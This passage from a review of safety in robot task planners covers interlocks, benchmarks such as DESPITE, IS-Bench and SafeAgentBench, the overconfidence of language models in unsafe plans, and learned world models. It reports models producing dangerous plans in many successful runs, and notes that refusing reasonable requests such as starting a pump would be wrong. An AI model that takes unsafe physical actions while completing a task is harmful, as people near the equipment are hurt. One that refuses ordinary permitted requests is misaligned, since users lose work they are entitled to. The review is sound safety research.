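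Their other approach, environment shaping, changes the surroundings and leaves the planner's model as it is. At the pump station, an engineer could fit an interlock that prevents the motor from starting while the guard is open. A closed guard then becomes a physical precondition for starting the motor, so an attempt with the guard open fails harmlessly and the learner can find out why. The interlock protects people even if the planner has no fact for the guard, although the planner's plans may then fail repeatedly. This approach requires an engineer who knows about the danger and can modify the equipment.

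### Testing success and harm separately

A planning test can measure harm only if somebody has described that harm. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* notes that the standard competition problems don't expose safety issues because they assume the facts and goals are complete. Several recent tests of language models as robot planners therefore score danger separately from success.

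*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks. Each action has preconditions and a danger condition, and a program checks both. For example, start-pump would require an open valve and would be dangerous if the guard were open. Of the 23 language models tested, the best planner failed to produce a valid plan on 0.4% of tasks but produced dangerous plans on 28.3%. Three proprietary reasoning models scored 71% to 81% on safety awareness, while proprietary models without reasoning and open-source reasoning models scored below 57%.

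*IS-Bench* (2025) tests whether household robots take precautions at the right time. It covers 161 scenarios with 388 risks and checks the order of the steps that reduce each risk, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, so more than half of its successes were unsafe. Prompting models to reason about safety raised Gemini-2.5-pro's score for precautions from 30.3% to 62.9%, but lowered task success by 9.4% on average across the models. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-pro date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) also found that robot-control agents often violated safety requirements during successful runs, and that a higher success rate did not necessarily mean better safety.

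Other tests give the robot a hazardous instruction and record whether it refuses. In SafeAgentBench, where 450 of the 750 tasks are hazardous, models refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. But starting a pump is a reasonable request, and the robot would be wrong to refuse it. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) therefore uses PDDL scenarios in which the language model has to identify the risk from the starting situation.

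A language model's confidence is a poor way to detect failures. In *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025), people judged as unsafe 15.5% of the plans from one GPT-4 planner in a simulated home. An explicit safety instruction reduced this only to 14.3%. Average confidence in the unsafe plans was about 90% without the instruction and 91% with it.

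### Safety in learned world models

Many newer robots predict the results of their actions with a world model, a learned program that is usually a neural network. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety. It traces how an error can pass from observations and memory through prediction and planning into action, and then into later updates of the model.

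Wang and colleagues distinguish information that is sufficient for the task from information that is sufficient for safety. Two situations can have the same predicted reward but differ in something the system must take into account to act safely. With the valve open, for example, the pump delivers the same flow whether the guard is open or closed, so a world model trained only to predict flow can leave out the guard's position without predicting any worse. The survey lists this as a risk of models that predict only what a task requires. Other models compress images into internal variables, which makes it hard to check whether they still contain information about a hazard. A model that generates realistic video is easier to inspect, but it may still get the physics wrong.

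Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested how well learned models can reject harmful actions when the danger is known. The experiments used seven artificial systems, each with 10 or 20 numerical variables that influence each other. In each of 300 episodes per system, a planner simulated six possible actions for three steps. It rejected any predicted to push a designated safety variable past a limit, and took no action if none remained. Every planner received the limit and noisy readings of the safety variable.

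The score compares a planner's rate of unsafe choices, *v*, with two reference planners:

(*v* − *v*_oracle) / (*v*_none − *v*_oracle)

The oracle simulates each action with the system's true equations, and the "none" planner assumes that actions change nothing. If these two make unsafe choices in 10% and 30% of episodes, a score of 0.25 means unsafe choices in 15% of episodes. The causal models learn which variables affect each variable and a separate rule for each one, while the unstructured models learn one network for the whole system.

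| Model used for prediction | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one | 20 variables, action sets two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best unstructured model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal, learned internal variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Causal, correct links supplied | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

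The causal model's advantage was clearest on the smaller systems when actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training. Its lead in the first column is within the noise, and the 20-variable results come from only two systems. When the model had to learn its own internal variables, it did worse than the unstructured models. For example, an action on the third observed variable changed the third internal variable, which might represent something else. Even with the correct links, the planner made more unsafe choices than the oracle. Madapathi attributes this to noisy observations and imperfectly learned rules, and suggests adding safety margins.

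An earlier version of the study reported that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, a common type of neural network. Madapathi withdrew the claim after rerunning the experiments. The original causal model had learned no links between variables in any run. Every action in the original task set the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so the test never required a model to predict indirect harm. The unsafe values also lay outside the training range. When Madapathi moved them inside it, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.
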